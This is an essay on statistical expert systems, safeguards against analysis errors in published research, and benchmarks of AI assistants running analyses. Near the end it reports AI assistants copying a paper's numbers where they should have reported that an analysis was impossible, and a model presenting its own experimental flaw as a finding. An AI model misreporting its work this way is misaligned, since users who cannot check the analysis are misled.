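An ordinary package would print the equation of this line without comment, even though the line starts at minus 386 bacteria. The counts are above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, which is a sign of a curve. A system like REX could detect this pattern and suggest analysing the logarithm of the count instead. The logarithm rises by the same amount every hour, so a straight line fits it perfectly.

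Gale compared this procedure to medicine, with a failed assumption as the disease, a test result as the symptom and a transformation as the treatment. Not everyone thought of data analysis as finding and fixing problems until none were left. Hand said the idea seemed particularly alien to the behavioural sciences.

The procedure can also miss errors, because data can pass every check and still give the wrong answer. In the exercise and sleep example, a hidden cause (calm jobs) produced a false indirect effect. If the variables in that example follow bell curves, the relationships are perfectly straight and the residuals look fine, so even a version of REX that accepted three variables would have found no problem to correct.

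### Student and GLIMPSE

Pregibon supplied the statistics for REX, and Gale turned them into a program. Gale wanted his next project, Student, to remove the need for a programmer. A statistician would work through real examples on the computer and answer questions about them, and Student would build a strategy from what it had recorded. Each time the statistician added an example, Student had to make sure that the earlier ones still came out the same way.

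The hope was that each workplace could then have its own version. A company's statistician would train Student on problems from the quality engineers' files, in the engineers' vocabulary. The engineers would consult Student and go back to the statistician only when it couldn't help.

REX could follow an analysis only because it controlled every step, which would annoy skilled users. GLIMPSE, an add-on for the regression package GLIM, left the user in charge and recorded each command so that it could offer help at any point. Typing one question mark brought up a reminder of the command's syntax. Typing two brought up menus and questions, and a user who was still stuck could ask for a complete command. But Gale noted that a beginner who always took the advice would be carrying out a mechanical search that the computer could have done alone.

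When Gale reviewed the field in the late 1980s, none of the programs for guiding an analysis had got beyond a feasibility demonstration. He didn't consider any of them even a prototype, meaning a version that a few friendly users could try. He still expected several commercial systems within ten years.

### Who wanted REX?

In 1991 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, published *The Future of Statistical Software*, the proceedings of a forum. It includes a talk in which Pregibon looked back on REX. Peng (2013), in *(Back to) The Future of Statistical Software #futureofstats*, quotes long passages from it.

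Pregibon said REX never had real users, only statisticians looking over his shoulder. The statisticians reacted badly because they would have done the analysis differently, and they wanted more control. Non-statisticians loved REX, but they wanted answers rather than a system and would have preferred to make even fewer decisions.

This is one builder's memory of some demonstrations, and nobody seems to have tested REX on a proper sample of users. But it fits Hand's prediction a few years earlier that experts would want a second opinion they could overrule, while non-experts would want the system to lead them. Gale also admitted that he and Pregibon had assumed, when they built REX, that users were willing to learn statistical concepts and vocabulary. He thought this was reasonable for many analysts but not for managers or people who seldom used statistics.

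Such people made up much of the market. *An Industry View* (Kirsch, 1991) describes the engineers and scientists at the manufacturer 3M, who used most statistical methods only once a month or once a quarter. They couldn't be expected to remember commands, and they relied on a trainer or local expert to vouch for what the software did. The main competitor to 3M's recommended statistics package was the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. *Guidance for One-Way ANOVA* (DuMouchel, 1991) says that most infrequent users "merely want the answer" and don't care which technique produced it.

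Pregibon also complained that statisticians objected to expertise in software but happily wrote textbooks containing the same expertise. The difference may be justified, because textbook readers decide for themselves whether the advice fits their case, while a program has to decide for them. DuMouchel observed that several statisticians given the same problem will each come back with a different answer, so any guidance will offend some of them.

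### The missing context

The other obstacle was subject-matter context, which Pregibon found even harder to put into software than statistical methods. He avoided it by limiting REX to the steps after someone has decided to run a regression, and conceded that the most interesting things statisticians do probably come before that.

Kirsch's example from industry shows how much this leaves out. In a drying process, engineers can control the temperature of the oven and the mass of the product. A standard experiment tries each at a low and a high level, which makes four combinations. As a simplification, suppose that drying depends on temperature divided by mass, and that "high" is twice "low". The four trials then give

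1/1 = 1, 2/1 = 2, 1/2 = 0.5 and 2/2 = 1.

Two of the four runs are equivalent for drying, so one of them is largely wasted. A program without this physics might still recommend the experiment, and might also suggest a model that adds the effects of temperature and mass. Fitted to these four results, that model predicts a drying effect of −0.375 at a mass of 3 and a temperature of 1, where the true value is 0.33.

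STATPATH, a system from 1983, tried to choose a method by asking the user a series of yes-or-no questions. But people who don't know which test to use often can't answer the questions that would decide it. Its designers spent a long time on the wording and still didn't think a non-statistician would understand all of it. Users could reply "unknown", and STATPATH would then follow both possibilities, but five such replies can produce 2⁵ = 32 lines of enquiry. Users who wrongly thought they had understood a question were a bigger problem, because nothing showed that their answers were wrong. Hand had similar trouble with his own program for choosing methods, which sometimes treated as two groups what the researcher thought of as two scores on one variable.

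Systems did better when they had a narrow scope. RX, which Robert Blum built for one database of rheumatology patients, contained a few hundred medical concepts and a map of which ones cause which. Given a possible cause and effect, it could search the map for anything that might influence either of them and plan an analysis that took these confounders into account. Most of the mediation studies in the previous section didn't account for confounders. But RX could find only the causes that somebody had put on the map, and adapting it to another medical database would have taken a lot more human work. MUSE, designed for a single industrial site, asked its users about their data and routine tasks, which they did know about, and worked out the method from their answers.

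In the discussion after Pregibon's talk, Keith Muller said that people who consult a statistician are often asking the wrong question of their data. He thought this might be why many statisticians had been cynical about expert systems from the start. "I emphatically agree," Pregibon replied, according to the National Research Council's *Afternoon Discussion* (1991), adding that the hardest part of an analysis was recognising the real problem. An expert system that starts from the user's question will answer that question even when it is the wrong one.

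### What caught on instead

Some much less ambitious tools were popular. Hand and two colleagues wrote BUMP, an interface to a difficult package for comparing groups. It asked questions in plain English, then wrote the commands and submitted them. Researchers at Hand's institute were enthusiastic. BUMP removed the difficulty that had kept non-experts away from the package, but it didn't supply any of the expertise they lacked. It couldn't look at the data, warn about false assumptions or examine the results.

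Hand also tried KENS, a sort of electronic reference book in which statisticians could look up a method and follow links to related topics. In *Practical experience in developing statistical knowledge enhancement systems*, Hand (1990) contrasts KENS with an expert system, because it gave people flexible access to expertise and left the decisions to them. After users assessed it, work began on two successors.

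The idea of suggesting next steps also survived. Young (1991), in *Afternoon Session Opening Remarks*, showed the forum a design in which a map of the analysis highlighted a sensible next step, such as selecting the data or defining a model. Users could ignore the suggestion. Carl Russell, another participant, pointed out that the packages JMP and Data Desk already let users call up the next step from any window. Pregibon said that those vendors had probably understood this before he did, "which is why they were successful where I was not".

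A suggested next step keeps an analysis moving but doesn't show whether the analysis was worth starting. Paul Tukey warned the forum against confusing ease of use with pretending that the world is simple. People who fit a straight line in Lotus when the data follow a curve, as with the bacteria, may miss what is going on. Kirsch suggested that software should rule out bad options and let the user choose among the reasonable ones. It could also remind people to ask questions such as whether the data were collected in random order.

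DuMouchel wanted software to run its checks in the background and explain the results in ready-made sentences. One of his examples, about 45 rats on three diets, begins "There is strong evidence that DIET affects GAIN". Wording like this would stop users from misreading a small p-value as a sign of no difference. But "affects" needs a justification, such as random assignment of the rats to diets, and the table of weights doesn't record how they were assigned. The program could add a warning, but DuMouchel predicted that if it added too many, people would write another program to remove the first four sentences of every paragraph.

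### Which obstacles have language models removed?

Language models have removed most of the technical obstacles. Gale estimated that a good programmer could encode about a million bits of knowledge a year, and that all of statistics came to about 100 billion bits. At that rate, the job would take one programmer 100,000 years. Gale didn't expect computers to learn from books and journals in the foreseeable future, because reading even an ordinary article takes so much background knowledge. Language models learn from exactly this kind of text. They also learn a great deal about the subjects Pregibon had to leave out, such as ovens and rheumatology.

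They can also talk to users in ordinary language, which changes the problem that STATPATH failed to solve. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, suggests that an assistant should ask whether anyone was measured more than once and whether some of the patients shared a clinic, rather than whether the observations are independent. Most researchers can answer the first two questions.

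AI agents still have some trouble translating practical concerns into statistical terms. *SleuthBench* (2026) tested agents on questions about tables of data, worded either for data scientists or for business users. The data-science version often named the statistical check to run, while the business version described a practical concern. Accuracy was 67.1% with the data-science wording and 62.1% with the business wording. This five-point drop is modest compared with STATPATH's difficulties, but it affects the people who most need the help.

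A model can't learn from reading what only the user knows. Zhu imagines someone asking whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more. The pattern depends on a few days with hardly any recorded steps. The person may have been inactive on those days or may have taken off their watch. Only they know which, but they may not realise that it matters, so the assistant has to think to ask. The same is true of Muller's wrong questions. A language model can ask what a comparison is for, which REX couldn't, but it first has to consider that the user's request might be the wrong one.

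It isn't clear how often assistants do this. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that users often make vague requests such as "analyze sales trends", and that an early misunderstanding can carry through the whole analysis if the agent doesn't ask what they mean. Zhu reviewed 60 AI systems for data analysis and found only seven with documented interaction guided by statistical principles, such as discussing with the user which confounders to include. The others may ask good questions without documenting it, and a documented feature may not work well. Zhu has also written instructions that make an existing assistant behave more like a consulting statistician, but hasn't yet evaluated whether they improve the science, which leaves them at about the same stage as REX.

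What non-experts want is the obstacle least likely to have changed. The people who saw REX wanted answers, and an AI assistant can give them answers without making them sit through any checks. Asking about watches and clinics takes time and may reveal that the data can't answer the question. A company whose customers only want the answer therefore has a reason to limit such questions, even though its assistant could ask them.

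Experts may have become less attached to control than the statisticians who watched REX and objected because they would have done the analysis differently. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had randomly assigned preferences, such as which outcome to measure and which population to study. The analysts went along with the agent in 86% of these choices, though they would have made some of them anyway, and several options may have been defensible.

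## Which safeguards reduced errors among package users?

The expert systems never reached ordinary users, so other people had to find simpler ways to keep bad analyses out of print. Methodologists wrote guidance, journals recruited statisticians as reviewers, programmers wrote checking tools, and a scientific committee renamed some genes. These are all safeguards, which are features, rules or checks intended to prevent a wrong analysis or catch it before anyone relies on it. They vary widely in how much they require of the person running the analysis, and few people have tested them properly.

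### Warnings and courses

The usual response to a common statistical mistake is to publish an article about it. Such an article can in principle address any kind of error, including a badly chosen question, but it works only if analysts come across it, recognise their own analysis in it and change what they do.

Factor analysis has one of the longest records of warnings. Psychologists were already explaining in the 1930s how principal components differ from a proper factor model. Preacher and MacCallum list further articles from 1979, 1986, 1993, 1995 and 1999 that criticised the usual combination of defaults, and 16 studies from 1994 to 2000 that used some or all of those defaults anyway. They thought the warnings had "rather little impact". Sixteen hand-picked examples can't establish a rate, but *Determining the Number of Factors to Retain in EFA* (Courtney, 2013) cites a 2006 review of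 60 articles in four journals, which found that 55 relied on the eigenvalue rule and the scree test. Only four used parallel analysis, which was about forty years old by then.

Spreadsheet users have also had plenty of advice. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Wrong formulas, typing slips and mistakes in moving data caused 71 of them, and all three kinds of error occurred in every period. In 1995 someone at the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign and recorded a fund's $1.3 billion loss as a gain. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that a wrongly entered date had cost it about $92 million.

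Official warnings didn't stop such failures either. In November 2023 the UK's data protection regulator told public bodies not to answer information requests with original spreadsheets, because these can contain hidden personal data. South Gloucestershire Council later published a spreadsheet whose hidden worksheets exposed the details of 625 people, and Thorne and Collins describe other cases like it. They collected only failures that became public, so we can't tell from their cases how many others the advice prevented.

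A course can reach people who would never look for advice, but the trials of training were mostly done on peer reviewers. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found five randomised comparisons of workshops, self-teaching or feedback from editors, and training didn't improve the reviewers' reports. Four of the comparisons were at a single emergency medicine journal. The fifth, at the BMJ, randomised 609 reviewers, but only 418 could be included in the analysis.

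No one seems to have run a randomized trial of whether teaching statistics to package users reduces the errors in their papers. A good course may well help, just as expertise helped the air-pollution researchers find their own mistake.

### Statistical reviewers at journals

A statistical reviewer reads a manuscript before the journal accepts it and asks for changes, so the review can catch errors that the authors don't suspect. The reviewer can object to an unsuitable test, a missing explanation or a conclusion that goes too far, but usually doesn't see the data.

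Ordinary reviewers miss many errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to BMJ reviewers. More than 400 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found at most about three of the nine errors.

Two early studies found large improvements in papers after statistical review, but neither had a comparison group. Altman reports that the share of acceptable papers rose from 28% in Schor and Karten's 1966 review to 74% when they repeated it after the Journal of the American Medical Association introduced statistical reviewing. In a BMJ pilot study of 45 papers, 11% were judged acceptable as submitted and 84% as published. Ordinary reviewers and editors also improve papers between submission and publication, so they probably produced some of the BMJ gain.

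Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, ran the kind of trial that can separate these effects. The Spanish journal Medicina Clínica sent every manuscript to two clinical reviewers as usual. The researchers then randomly divided 129 manuscripts into four groups:

1. clinical reviewers only;
2. clinical reviewers and a statistician;
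3. clinical reviewers, with a letter suggesting that they use a reporting checklist;
4. clinical reviewers with the letter, and a statistician.

Two raters who didn't know which group each paper was in scored it before and after review. They gave 1 to 5 points on each of 36 items, such as the study design and the description of the sample, so totals could range from 36 to 180. The 115 papers that completed the process started with an average score of 84.5. Papers gained about 4.6 points without a statistician and 10.1 with one, a difference of 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The checklist letter added 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), so it may have had no effect.

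Review by a statistician improved papers modestly. Papers that a statistician reviewed had final scores of about 94 out of 180, compared with about 89 for the others. The largest gains were in the description of quantitative methods and in clear reporting, each about half a point on the five-point scale.

The trial has some weaknesses. When the raters guessed whether a statistician had reviewed a paper, they were right 61% of the time. That could be luck, but they may sometimes have recognised a statistician's influence and scored the paper more generously. The trial was also a weak test of the checklist, because nobody asked the reviewers whether they had used it.

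Bruce and colleagues found only one other randomised trial of statistical reviewers, and it also favoured using them. It took place at the same journal, and its researchers could analyse only 43 of 82 manuscripts. Both trials used a scale that measures whether a paper describes the research clearly enough for readers to judge it, not how good the research is, so a paper might gain points for fully describing a wrong analysis.

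Many journals publish some papers without statistical review, which limits how many errors it can prevent. Altman reported that the share of leading medical journals where every published paper had statistical review rose from 15% to 37% between two surveys about ten years apart, the second in 1993–1995. The rise doesn't seem to have continued. When Hardwicke and Goodman surveyed editors in 2017 for *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* (2020), 23% of 107 journals had a statistician review every paper, compared with the 33% they give for the 1990s. The samples are small and cover different journals, so the fall may not be real. Only 29% of the journals they approached gave usable answers, and those that value statistical review were probably more likely to reply.

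Among the 36 journals that rarely or never used statistical review, nine said they lacked the resources or couldn't find reviewers. Most editors thought it was valuable, so persuading them further probably wouldn't help much.

Someone also has to act on the reviewer's comments. Hardwicke and Goodman describe a leading emergency medicine journal that still printed many errors statisticians had pointed out. Some authors said they had fixed a problem when they hadn't, and others ignored or disputed the comments. Some comments never reached the authors, and no editor followed them up. In the BMJ pilot study, seven papers were still unacceptable on publication, and four of them had the same problem.

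### Automatic checks before publication

A journal can run statcheck, a program that recalculates reported p-values, on every submission and have an editor ask the authors to correct or explain any mismatch. The authors don't need to know how the program works, and the journal doesn't need a statistician. The publisher PsychOpen does this with its psychology journals.

In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024), Nuijten and Wicherts tested whether running statcheck during peer review reduces errors. They compared two journals that adopted it, Psychological Science and the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology, with two similar journals that didn't, using more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 results from before and after the change. Mismatches fell considerably faster at the journals that used statcheck, and so did the more serious mismatches that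 change whether a result is significant.

The two control journals matter because reporting errors had been declining in several psychology journals anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors fell from 10% to 4% of results at a statcheck journal and from 10% to 8% at a control journal. Two of the statcheck journal's six percentage points of improvement would probably have come without the program, so the program might explain the other four.

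The journals chose to adopt statcheck, though, and may have made other improvements at the same time. Psychological Science, for example, had also started giving badges to papers that share their data, but these papers don't seem to contain fewer reporting errors, so the badges probably don't explain the difference. Authors might also have moved more results into tables, where statcheck can't read them. Randomly choosing which submissions to check would help separate statcheck's effect from that of other improvements, and checking a sample of the published papers by hand would show whether errors remained in the tables.

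The program can discourage good practice as well. Suppose the researcher with the sixteen scores from the Notre Dame exercise also compares men and women on two other measures. To allow for three tests, a Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value of .024 by three:

.024 × 3 = .072.

If the researcher reports the corrected result as t(14) = 2.53, p = .072, statcheck is likely to flag a serious error, because the t value and degrees of freedom imply p = .024. Statcheck would give no warning if the researcher left out the correction. An editor who understands the correction can ignore the flag, but that takes some judgement.

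Statcheck can't detect a wrong test that the author reports accurately, so removing every mismatch would not reduce errors in the choice of method.

### Spreadsheets that turn genes into dates

By default, Excel converts anything that looks like a date into a date. When someone opens a list of genes, MARCH1 becomes 1 March and SEPT2 becomes 2 September. Excel gives no warning by default, and the list may have thousands of rows. Some names end up as five-digit numbers because Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so 1 March 2016 is stored as 42430.

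Biologists first reported the problem in 2004, in the journal BMC Bioinformatics. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, by Ziemann and colleagues (2016), found damaged names in 704 of 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists, or 19.6%. The papers appeared in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015.

That study got a lot of attention in the technology press and on social media. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected the error rate to fall afterwards, so they screened papers from the years before and after:

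| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Excel gene lists | 936 | 1,491 | 1,579 | 1,412 | 1,653 | 1,823 | 2,223 |
| Papers with errors | 30.1% | 32.9% | 29.8% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 32.4% | 31.4% |

The overall rate was 30.9%, higher than the earlier 19.6% partly because Abeysooriya and colleagues covered many more journals and also looked for the five-digit numbers, so comparing the two figures doesn't establish a rise. But within their own series, the publicity made no visible difference. Even BMC Bioinformatics, where biologists had first reported the problem, had errors in 19 of 77 papers with gene lists.

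Advice failed here even though users can easily prevent the error by formatting the column as text before pasting in the gene names. Someone who doesn't know that Excel changes gene names has no reason to do this.

According to *The importance of being the HGNC*, in 2020 the committee that names human genes agreed new symbols for 27 genes with the researchers who worked on them. MARCH1, for example, became MARCHF1, which Excel does not convert to a date. The new symbols protect anyone who uses them, including people who don't know about the problem.

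But old lists still contain the old names, and other species have vulnerable gene names too. Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded gene names from across the animal, plant and fungal kingdoms into Excel and found 1,544 that it turned into dates. The software's language also matters. AGO2 seems safe in English, but in a few files it had become 2 August, perhaps because August is "agosto" in Italian and Spanish.

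*Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing the names, seems to contain the only count since the renaming. Of 81 files with gene names that accompanied papers from June 2022, 28 (35%) contained date errors. The table above shows shares of papers, but Abeysooriya and colleagues also counted files, and about 23% of those from 2020 had errors. With only 81 files, the true rate for 2022 could be anywhere from about 24% to 45%, and the two studies looked at different journals. There is no sign of a fall, but it was early to expect one, because researchers may have prepared many of the 2022 files with old gene lists.

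The tool repaired 22 of the 28 files. It had trouble with "Mar-01" and "Mar-02" if the file had no other description of the gene. MARC1 and MARCH1 are different genes, but Excel can turn both into 1 March, and the cell alone then doesn't show which gene it was. Checking a file at the end therefore can't replace keeping the names intact.

In October 2023 Fifadra announced in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that all users of recent versions could switch off the conversion of letters and numbers to dates. Users can also ask for a warning when they open certain files. But they have to find the setting, and it doesn't work while a macro (a small program that automates steps in Excel) is running. Microsoft has a good reason to keep the conversion as the default, because most people who type "1 March" into Excel want a date. The free spreadsheets LibreOffice and Gnumeric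 left gene names alone when Abeysooriya and colleagues tested them, so a different default is possible.

No count seems to cover papers written since the new setting arrived. The setting probably hasn't helped much, because it protects only people who know about the problem, and they could already protect their files by formatting the column as text.

### Better factor analysis, as an add-on and as a default

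In 2000, Brian O'Connor published commands that let SPSS and SAS users run parallel analysis instead of relying on the eigenvalue rule. Courtney explains how to install a later add-on that puts five alternatives to the rule in an SPSS menu.

The alternatives are much better. Courtney reports a simulation by Ruscio and Roche, who created 10,000 data sets with known numbers of factors and counted how often each method found the right number:

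| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalue rule | 9% |
| Parallel analysis | 76% |
| Comparison data | 87% |

The comparison data method creates artificial data sets with one factor, two factors and so on, and picks the number of factors that best reproduces the eigenvalues of the real data. Ruscio and Roche both invented and tested the method, and none of their data sets had more than five factors, so it may do less well on other data. It agreed with parallel analysis in 78% of the data sets, and in those cases the answer was right 92% of the time.

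Making these methods available wasn't enough to replace the eigenvalue rule, which was still common in the Spanish journals more than a decade after O'Connor's commands appeared. Users have to run those commands in the syntax window, which most beginners ignore, and the menu version needs a separate installation.

PROCESS was also a free add-on, yet thousands of psychologists installed it, perhaps because it gave them a result they wanted to report and couldn't easily get from SPSS. The factor analysis add-ons replaced a number that SPSS already printed with one that took more work to get. They help researchers who doubt the default, but most users had no reason to doubt it.

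Newer packages have changed the defaults. JASP and jamovi are free, menu-driven packages that run on R. By default, both use parallel analysis to set the number of factors, and jamovi also uses an oblique rotation. A student who keeps the default settings therefore gets the method that specialists have recommended for decades.

If real data resembled those in the simulation, this change alone would raise the share of analyses with the right number of factors from about 9% to 76%. Nobody seems to have checked whether published factor analyses from JASP or jamovi are better than those from SPSS. As with any default, when parallel analysis fails, the researchers who rely on it will all make the same error. The default also doesn't affect whether the researcher asked sensible questions in the questionnaire.

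### Plans fixed in advance

None of these safeguards does much about p-hacking. Each specification a researcher tries may be correct on its own, and the paper needn't mention the ones that gave an unwelcome result. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. Nuijten recommends it along with data sharing and statcheck.

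Researchers often depart from their plans. In 2021 Aline Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered studies in Psychological Science with their plans. Only two had followed the plan exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its changes and nine disclosed none. A change may be justified, since a plan can turn out to be unworkable or mistaken. But readers can't judge a change they don't know about, and few will look up the original plan.

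With a registered report, the journal also enforces the plan. It reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided they carry out the plan properly. This gives them less reason to hunt for a significant p-value. Also in 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, but only 44% of 71 registered reports did.

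The large gap between registered reports and ordinary papers doesn't measure how many errors registered reports prevent. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas or to repeat studies they already doubt. Journals also tend to reject ordinary papers with disappointing results, which would produce part of the gap even without p-hacking.

A preregistered plan can also lock in a mistake. If the researcher with the sixteen scores had preregistered a test that ignores the pairs, following the plan would have given the wrong p-value. A reviewer of a registered report could point this out in time to change the plan. In the exercise, sleep and mood example, a reviewer could also ask about calm jobs while the researchers could still add a question about work to their survey. If a statistician raised the issue only after reading the finished paper, it would be too late to add the question.

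### Did the safeguards that need no judgement do best?

The table lists the safeguards roughly in order of the strength of the evidence about them, whether favourable or not. An error of method here means an error in choosing or setting up the analysis.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Result | Errors it can catch | What it needs from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical reviewer | Two randomised trials at one journal | Better papers | Reporting, visible errors of method, overstated conclusions | To act on the comments |
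| Checklist for reviewers | Randomised trials | No clear effect | Mostly missing information | Nothing, but the reviewer has to use it |
| statcheck at journals | Before-and-after comparison with control journals | Steeper fall in errors | Mismatched p-values | To correct the number |
| Registered report | Comparison with ordinary papers | Far fewer positive results | p-hacking, errors of method, poor questions | To write a plan and follow it |
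| Preregistration alone | Comparison of plans with papers | Frequent departures from plans | p-hacking | The same, without a journal to enforce it |
| Warnings and guidance | Counts of errors over time | Little or no visible change | Any, in principle | To find the advice, understand it and apply it |
| Renaming genes | One small count afterwards | No fall visible yet | Damaged gene names | To use an up-to-date list |
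| Add-ons and optional settings | Counts of methods in papers | Little visible change for factor analysis | One specific error of method or data handling | To know that the default is a problem |
| Better defaults | Simulations only | Large gain in simulated data | One specific error of method | Nothing |

The evidence only partly supports the idea that automatic safeguards worked best. Statcheck has good evidence behind it, and warnings, which depend entirely on the user's judgement, have one of the worst records. But better defaults and new gene names require almost no effort from users, and nobody has yet shown that either reduced errors in published papers. The safeguard with the strongest evidence is a person with a great deal of judgement, who doesn't have to be the user.

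The more successful safeguards all reach people who haven't asked for them. A statistical reviewer or a statcheck report arrives whether or not the authors suspect an error, and a journal can refuse to publish until they respond. Guidance, add-ons and optional settings help only those who look for them. Reviewers in the Spanish trial were also free to ignore the checklist letter, which could explain why it had so little effect.

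These safeguards can't be compared fairly, because they deal with different errors. Recalculating a p-value is much easier than working out whether a hidden cause explains an indirect effect. The safeguards that work without judgement deal with errors that somebody had already defined precisely enough to program. No such definition exists for a wrong question, and nobody has shown that any of these safeguards makes wrong questions less common. Registered reports seem the most promising, because a reviewer can ask what a comparison is for before anyone collects the data.

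## How well do AI assistants choose and carry out an analysis?

Someone uploads the sixteen Notre Dame scores to an AI assistant and asks whether men do better than women. Within a minute or two, the assistant goes through all four of Hand's tasks:

1. It turns the request into something the data can answer, such as whether the men's average is higher than the women's (refine the question).
2. It picks a specification, including the test, the rows to leave out and what to do about missing scores (choose the technique).
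3. It writes code, usually in Python or R, runs it, and repairs it if it fails (apply the technique).
4. It writes a paragraph on what the result means (interpret the result).

The user can ask to see the code or question any of these choices, but doesn't have to. If the file has no column showing which man is paired with which woman, the assistant has to either ask the user about pairs or treat the sixteen people as unrelated. SPSS wouldn't prompt the user about pairs, but its menu at least lists a paired test next to the unpaired one.

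SPSS now has an AI Output Assistant, which covers only the last step of an analysis. According to IBM, which owns SPSS, users select part of the output and ask a language model to explain it. They still choose the procedure themselves. SPSS has also made mediation analysis, one of the more demanding procedures, easier to reach. *IBM SPSS Statistics 32 at a glance* (Anu J R, 2026) lists it among the new features, so users no longer need an add-on. An IBM brochure promotes mediation analysis alongside the assistant, as a way to make "more targeted, confident decisions". With the exercise, sleep and mood data, SPSS would calculate the false indirect effect and the assistant could explain it in fluent English. It is unclear whether the assistant would also mention hidden causes such as calm jobs.

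### Running somebody else's code

An assistant has the fewest decisions to make when it is given a published study's data and code and only has to reproduce the results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 such tasks drawn from 54 papers. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. For the rest, the researchers kept only results that came out the same all three times they ran the code themselves, so a wrong answer was the assistant's error.

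They tested Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, three times each:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given only the study's files | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with the published paper added | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with the paper and a request to match it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

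Codex often failed before it reached any statistics. Published code tends to need extra software or refer to folders that exist only on the author's computer. Claude Code repaired every such problem, but Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the tasks. When Codex did answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

The last two rows matter more for someone who can't check the work. When the assistants could read the published paper, they sometimes copied its numbers instead of reporting that the analysis was impossible. Alizadeh and colleagues also told them to look for defensible alternatives and pick the results closest to the paper's. They present the fall from 100% to 70% for Claude Code as an effect of this request, but the assistants also had the paper in that test, and the paper alone had already brought Claude Code down to 63.3%. The request seems to have made a difference only to Codex,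 which went from 27 correct answers out of 30 to 18. (Ten tasks are too few to say much about how a user's wishes affect an analysis, which the next section takes up.)

### From an aim to a finished analysis

Most non-experts have some data and an aim, but no code. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with hospital records of 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. A published study had already analysed the records, so they had results to compare with. Between February and July 2026 they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the data 27 times. In nine runs the model received only the data and had to propose research questions. In another nine it received three aims, and had to write a plan and carry it out. In the other nine it received a detailed plan.

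| Stage | Hand's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Propose questions | Refine the question | 18 questions, rated 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty |
| Write a plan | Choose the technique | All 9 plans named suitable methods |
| Write and run the code | Apply the technique | 17 of 18 runs finished, many with errors in the details |
| Report the numbers | Interpret the result | Nearly all matched the program's output |
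| Explain the findings | Interpret the result | 8 of 17 accounts satisfactory, 7 with minor issues, 2 with serious errors |

The errors in the third row produced no error messages. One aim was to find how long patients' sight took to reach a certain standard. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes, but seven of the nine runs without a supplied plan used 5,794 because the code excluded cases exactly on a boundary, much as "over 18" excludes people who are 18. A detailed plan fixed this in seven of the eight runs that finished.

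The detailed plan also left the number of injections out of the main model and gave the reason, but all eight finished runs included it. In the published analysis, eyes that started with vision five letters better on an eye chart reached the standard at 1.43 times the rate of the others. Four of the eight runs came close to this figure. The other four produced figures between 1.22 and 1.26, which would have looked plausible to a user who had seen the good plan.

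Reading the plan was a poor way to check the code. Two of the best plans led to some of the worst analyses, and the vaguest plan led to one of the most accurate selections of eyes. Repeating the analysis was little better. Without a supplied plan, two of the three versions of Claude that Wu and colleagues tried made the same boundary error in all six runs, so a careful user could have run the analysis six times and got 5,794 every time.

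Matching the published numbers didn't make an analysis right, because the published analysis had faults of its own. It didn't account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, which is essentially the mistake of ignoring the pairs in the Notre Dame exercise. It also used a model that assumes a factor's proportional effect stays constant over time, and several variables violated this assumption. Claude did the same, and no run tested the assumption. When Wu and colleagues later told Claude to run such checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

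### Newer models and less tidy work

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were no longer the best models by the end of 2026. Mollick, who had early access to Anthropic's newest model, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, but some of the coding slips in the eye study may well have become rarer since.

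The research group Epoch AI has tested recent models on its own work, by the standards it applies to its staff. An October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement.

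AI assistants can mistake a flaw in an experiment for a finding, an error any statistician would recognize. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the trials produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. This conclusion would have been wrong even if the rest of the analysis had been perfect.

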